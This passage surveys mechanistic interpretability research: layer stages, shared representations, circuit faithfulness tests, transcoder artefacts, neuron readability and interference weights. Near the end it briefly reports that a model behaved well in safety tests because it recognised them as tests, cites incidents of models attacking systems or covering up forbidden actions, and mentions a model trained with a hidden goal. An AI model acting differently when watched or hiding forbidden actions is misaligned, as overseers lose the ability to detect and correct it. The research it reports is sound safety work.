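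Such stages also appear in a transformer trained on simpler, artificial data. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports that this model first learns which tokens follow which, using only its initial layers. Later in training, it represents the deepest structure in its middle layers and uses the second half to refine its prediction. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also finds that the late layers of protein models mostly refine the output.

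### Do longer problems use more layers?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed maths problems. Layers in the second half were important for the current prediction but had little effect on computation at later tokens. This fits the belief circuit, where the drinks' addresses are in place by layer 38 of 80 and the remaining lookups happen at the last token.

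Another result from Csordás and colleagues is harder to reconcile with circuits that chain several steps. The models didn't use deeper layers for problems with more steps, and in arithmetic all the input tokens stayed important until about the middle of the model, whichever step they belonged to. They found no sign that the model used the result of one step in the next. When they compared a shallow and a deep Qwen model, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) likewise finds that each middle layer changes the vector's direction less in deeper models.

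However, these measurements cover whole layers, so they could miss a chain that uses only a few components in each layer. The results were also less clear for two-step factual questions than for arithmetic. In Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, the intermediate results of a calculation appeared in order and affected the answer at successive depths. Models can evidently chain steps internally, but that doesn't mean they normally use more layers for longer problems.

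### A format that many circuits can read

A circuit can use another circuit's result only if it can read the form in which that result is stored. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether different circuits read the same representation. The researchers replaced the J-lens direction for "France" with the one for "China" in the middle layers, making the same edit for several questions. The model's answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the currency also changed to the yuan. Anthropic takes this as evidence that all four lookups read one shared representation, because if each lookup had its own copy, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

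The researchers repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question for each. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101, or 53%. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly visible in the lens before the edit. The results support a shared format for at least some concepts.

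In the middle layers, MLPs also amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and some attention heads seem to specialise in copying these directions between tokens. Removing the top 1% of these heads changed the lens readings considerably, but it changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% after removing random heads.

To find out what depends on this format, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers. They spared words that the model was already likely to say next, so that they wouldn't simply block the answer. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were:

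| Little or no loss | Large loss |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Open-ended trivia questions |
| Judging sentiment or grammar | Summaries and translations |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

With the strongest form of removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model also scored well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other tasks in the right-hand column. It still wrote fluently, and it solved maths problems much better when it could write out the steps, which reduced the need to keep intermediate results in its activations.

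The results in the table don't divide neatly into recall and reasoning. Performance held up on multiple-choice questions but fell on open-ended trivia, perhaps because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Not all eight circuits seem to use the shared format. Editing it changes the second step of a factual chain and the planned rhyme, but doesn't move line breaks. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the format.

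### Errors that follow from this structure

If a model computes a result after the layers that could use it, it should fail even when it has all the necessary knowledge. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) corrected up to 66% of wrong two-step answers by back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, if they chose the best pair of layers for each question. Averaging should cause errors in longer texts because the extra tokens dilute the signal, which is why the sparse model closed long nested lists with a single bracket.

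The order of the text should matter too. If the answer options come before the question, the model has to process them without using any information from the question. Repeating the whole prompt should help, because the second copy of the options comes after the first copy of the question.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved the results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was given a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th, repeating the prompt raised its accuracy from 21% to 97%.

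Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long didn't help, so these gains came from the repeated content and not just from extra tokens. However, Greenblatt later found that Gemini 3 Pro did better with filler numbers, so newer models may be able to use extra positions in other ways. *PARTREP* (2026) points out that doubling a prompt's length by repeating it quadruples the computation for attention, and proposes repeating only selected tokens.

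When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They attribute this to the models often restating parts of the question as they reason, which already provides a second copy of those parts.

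## How complete and reliable the circuit descriptions are

Researchers have tested the eight circuits in such different ways that their headline figures don't share a scale:

| Circuit | Unit of description | Prompts | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a pattern | Attention heads | Random tokens and ordinary text | Nearly all the benefit of context, in small attention-only models |
| Closing a quotation mark | Single weights | One Python task | Almost perfect when everything else stays fixed |
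| Choosing a name | Attention heads | 15 templates | 87% of the logit difference |
| Recalling a fact | Layers and heads | About 1,200 prompts | Attention extracts the answer for 68% |
| Chaining two facts | Features and J-lens directions | One traced prompt, 50 for swaps | 54–70% of swaps change the answer |
| Adding two numbers, in Haiku | Features | One traced sum, 10,000 to label the features | No overall figure |
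| Breaking a line | Features and a curve | Prose at widths from 15 to 150 | 91% for separating breaks from other tokens |
| Choosing a rhyme | Features | 25 poems | 70% of lines end with the inserted word |

The 87% for names measures how well 26 heads perform the task alone, while the 70% for rhymes measures how often an edit controls the end of a line. Of the circuits in the table, only those for names and quotation marks have a score for how well they work alone, and each covers one narrow task.

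The most precise description, of the quotation-mark circuit, also has the narrowest range and comes from a model that OpenAI trained to be readable.

### Why a score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure depends on the test used. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders re-examined several published circuits, including the one for names, and found that faithfulness scores were very sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation.

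One such detail is what replaces the output of a removed head. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences without a repeated name. If the averages had come from the ordinary test sentences, where one name always occurs twice, the removed heads would still supply some information about the repetition, and a circuit could pass even if it lacked some of the heads that detect the repetition. The two ablations test the circuit on different tasks, so their scores can differ without either being wrong.

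How strict the test is also depends on whether researchers remove heads or connections. Removing every head outside the circuit leaves all the connections among the 26 heads in place, including those the circuit diagram doesn't show, so removing every connection that isn't in the diagram is a stricter test.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a circuit's failures on individual prompts. If the full model has a logit difference of 3 on every prompt, and the circuit has 6 on half of them and 0 on the rest, both average 3. The circuit's faithfulness is then 100%, even though it gives the right and wrong answers equal logits on half the prompts.

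Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Patching* that researchers can find systematically different circuits for the same task depending on which corrupted prompts they use for comparison. Their method compares rewordings of a prompt instead, which removes that arbitrary choice, but researchers still have to decide which rewordings pose the same task.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

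A circuit that passes a faithfulness test may be only one of many that would pass. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10^43 possible sets, and any search covers only a tiny fraction of them.

To test whether mechanistic explanations are unique, Meloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

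A made-up network shows how this can happen. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and it has four neurons:

y = [max(0, a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1)] + [max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)]

The network answers "true" if y is above 0.5. Each bracket equals 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so either pair of neurons is a perfect circuit. The left pair computes "at least one, but not both", and the right pair computes "a without b, or b without a". Someone who found only the left pair would have a faithful circuit and a sensible explanation, but would miss the other half of the network.

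The completeness test would expose the missing half, because the network still works without the left pair. It couldn't distinguish between two interpretations that fit the same neurons. Any of the explanations may be enough to predict or control a model, but a claim about how the model actually works needs evidence against the others.

Researchers can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the field to brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Drori's pruned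 circuit for a nonsensical task is a similar case.

Meloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. For the name circuit, one alternative could be the best circuit that the same search finds in an untrained copy of GPT-2 small. If that circuit scored nearly as well, the name circuit's 87% score would be weak evidence that it explains the trained model's behavior.

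### A common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on the same tasks and models. Its tasks include choosing a name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The benchmark measures faithfulness f at many circuit sizes, where k is the share of connections in the circuit, and combines the results in two ways:

performance = ∫ f(k) dk

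distance from the model = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

A circuit can get a higher performance score while matching the full model less closely. For example, a circuit that leaves out the attention heads that make the right answer less likely might have an f of 1.2, meaning it does 20% better than the full model. This raises its performance score but also puts it 0.2 away from the model it is meant to describe.

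The best methods for locating circuits in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark were those based on attribution patching and those that learn an on/off switch for each connection. The benchmark also tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. The best of these learned the location from labelled examples. Features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features, did no better than the individual numbers in the vector.

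The benchmark lets researchers tell whether a new search method is an improvement. It doesn't test the explanations people then write for a circuit's parts. For ordinary language models, nobody has a complete circuit to compare results against.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Four of the eight circuits come largely from attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model does. The published examples were therefore selected from the prompts on which the method worked. They show that Haiku can plan a rhyme or chain two facts, but they don't reliably show how much of its computation is this easy to follow.

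The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why a head attends where it does. When Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" with "large", its graph has features for smallness and for opposites, which together activate features for largeness. Information about "small" reaches the end of the prompt through attention heads, but the graph can't show whether the word "opposite" made those heads attend to "small". For a circuit such as induction, where the main step is finding the right position, the graph would omit that step.

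In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method for filling this gap on the Transformer Circuits Thread. If the vectors at both positions are sums of features, the attention score splits into one term for every pair:

score(i,j) = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) W_QK f_b(j)ᵀ / √d + error terms

Here f_a(i) is the contribution of feature a at the query position, and f_b(j) is the contribution of feature b at the key position. In the antonym example, a large term for "opposite" in the query and "small" in the key would mean that these features direct the heads' attention to the word to reverse.

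The method makes the graphs more complete but much larger. With 100 active features at each position, each head has 10,000 terms for every pair of positions. A high score also doesn't fully explain why a head attends to a token. For example, a head may attend to "small" mainly because the other tokens scored lower.

### Transcoders that skip a step

Transcoder features can misrepresent the order of a calculation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues this using a toy model that takes true/false inputs and performs a known calculation in several steps. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the model's output but replaced the chain of steps with a sum of one-step routes.

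The incentive comes from the penalty on active features. Suppose a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" in layer 5 and "Texas" into "Austin" in layer 10, all at the same token. A faithful transcoder has one active feature in each of these layers. But a cross-layer feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers too:

| Transcoder | Feature in layer 5 | Feature in layer 10 | Active features |
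|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Reads "Dallas", writes "Texas" | Reads "Texas", writes "Austin" | 2 |
| Shortcut | Reads "Dallas", writes "Texas" in layer 5 and "Austin" in layer 10 | None | 1 |

Both versions produce exactly the same vectors, and the shortcut has the smaller penalty. The shortcut's graph would show "Dallas" leading directly to "Austin", although the model gets there through "Texas".

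The shortcut needs more features in total. A model that handles 100 cities and ten kinds of question could need up to 1,000 features for the combinations, compared with 110 for the separate parts. A transcoder has a limited number of features, so the shortcut should be useful mainly for combinations that are common in the training data. In 2025, Anthropic described a related failure in another toy model, where a transcoder memorised a frequently repeated input instead of learning the general rule.

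The cross-layer design also has a good justification. Several layers in a row often strengthen the same signal, and a separate feature for each layer would fill the graph with repetition. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to collapse such chains into one feature, but the penalty that encourages this also encourages collapsing real intermediate steps.

Tests on the original model can help separate the steps it really uses from artefacts of the cross-layer transcoder. In Haiku, the swap from Texas to California showed that the intermediate step is real. There is less evidence for the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the same graph, and a cross-layer transcoder could create such a route even if the model doesn't use it. Per-layer transcoders offer another check, since their features can't write to later layers. If they also show the direct route, it is less likely to be an artefact.

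### Features or the model's own neurons

Researchers train transcoders and sparse autoencoders because they came to regard neurons as unreadable. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons spreads them over overlapping combinations of neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence.

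Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the best-known example in 2019. In an image model, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination. After ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

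Cammarata's essay reports a far higher share of interpretable neurons in language models than earlier work did. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or "pole", separately. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

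Many jobs that seem unrelated turn out to be offshoots of other jobs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% is therefore hard to measure precisely, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and advises against relying on the exact number.

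A companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gives firmer measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, the "experts". Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. When a neuron was removed, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that the test could restore.

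The 95% figure comes from telling passages that activate a neuron apart from random text, which is easier than telling them apart from similar passages. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of texts also matters because interpretability should help most with behaviour that nobody expects. The descriptions therefore also need tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and new patterns introduced in the prompt.

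inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the sparsity figures come from a single model. The study applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models and counted the neurons that each needed per token. In the four families of ordinary dense models, the count rose with size:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
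| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smaller Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the larger one. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs about 20 times as many for each token. In Goodfire's model, Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, out of the pruning. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, so the model looks less sparse.

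These counts show that a complete explanation gets longer as models grow, but not that the neurons are hard to read. So far, inneratom-ai hasn't tested the 90% claim. A narrow behaviour may need far fewer neurons than a whole prediction does. According to the study, researchers at Transluce showed in 2025 that neuron circuits can be both small and faithful.

Shone and Dunlap, in a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream rather than which texts activate them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. These results support using neurons as units for tracing how a model processes a single prompt. They are weaker evidence that each neuron has a single function, because the same neuron can serve unrelated purposes at different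 times. For example, one neuron promotes "John" both in the name of a password cracker and in the name of a Gospel.

In practical tests reported in their companion post, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. An advantage of neurons is that they are already part of the model, whereas a transcoder needs expensive training and then describes a substitute for the model.

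Researchers have traced several of the best-known circuits, such as the one for planning a rhyme, only with learned features. The main weakness of these features is their reconstruction error, which was 21.7% even in the largest transcoder for Haiku. To compare the two kinds of unit directly, researchers could trace the same prompts in the same model with each, then test which graph better predicts the effects of new interventions.

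### Connections that serve no purpose

Even if a model's units were readable, researchers would still need to explain the connections between them. An attribution graph describes one prompt, but a full account of a model would list which units influence which others on every prompt, and that requires reading the weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that some of these weights are a side effect of compression, and that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

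Unrelated features can appear connected because they share the residual stream. If thousands of features share 256 dimensions, they can't all have perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√256, or 0.06, so a feature that writes along one of them also slightly affects anything that reads along the other.

Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes an example from a one-layer transformer. The model correctly continues "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", with "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only hurt the model's predictions, though other paths through the model nearly always outweigh it.

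To find such weights, the researchers measured each one's effect on the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_p(a)

The score depends on the variance of a, the amounts the weight adds to each token's logit, with each token weighted by its probability p. A weight that only changes the logits of improbable tokens scores near zero, however large the weight is. The researchers also measured helpfulness, the change in loss when they removed the weight.

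Connections with large weights were not reliably helpful. Sorting connections by effectiveness instead of weight worked much better and moved the correct "E" to second place among the outputs of "IN". Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

Removing 85% of the weights still left far too many to read. The transformer has 2.9 million parameters, but writing out every connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million weights. About 50 million remain after the cut, 17 times the number of original parameters. The researchers suspect that better units than their transcoder features would need fewer connections.

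Neurons might be those units, but they too pass information through the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression in both would create too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about the neurons while many of the weights between them mean nothing.

### Why two laboratories changed course

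In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that the field's useful results have come from a very incomplete understanding of models, and that near-complete understanding still looks far out of reach. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first.

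In an example from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers computed a vector by subtracting the model's activations on prompts about talking to a real user from its activations on prompts about being tested. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations as it ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector.

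DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction error. Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team learned little in the first half of that year. It learned more from practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting new hypotheses, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

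The team is also wary of findings from toy models and GPT-2 small, which may have quirks that larger models don't share. This concern applies to the induction, quotation-mark and name circuits, though induction heads do appear in models of many sizes.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to explain fully how models function, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models do more reasoning without writing it down, so people can catch fewer problems by reading their output. Another is a series of incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

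Neither laboratory claims to have shown that full reverse engineering is impossible. DeepMind's researchers say that some of the field should continue with it, and they accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries. But they think too many researchers already choose such work out of curiosity. One commenter on their post replied that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work in advance by its applications, and that a limit of ten years would have excluded both.

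*The pragmatic interpretability trap* also argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that only look at a model's outputs, only projects that improve a score will continue, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better. DeepMind's proposal partly allows for this, because a measurable task can require understanding. In one such exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and their colleagues had to work out what it was.
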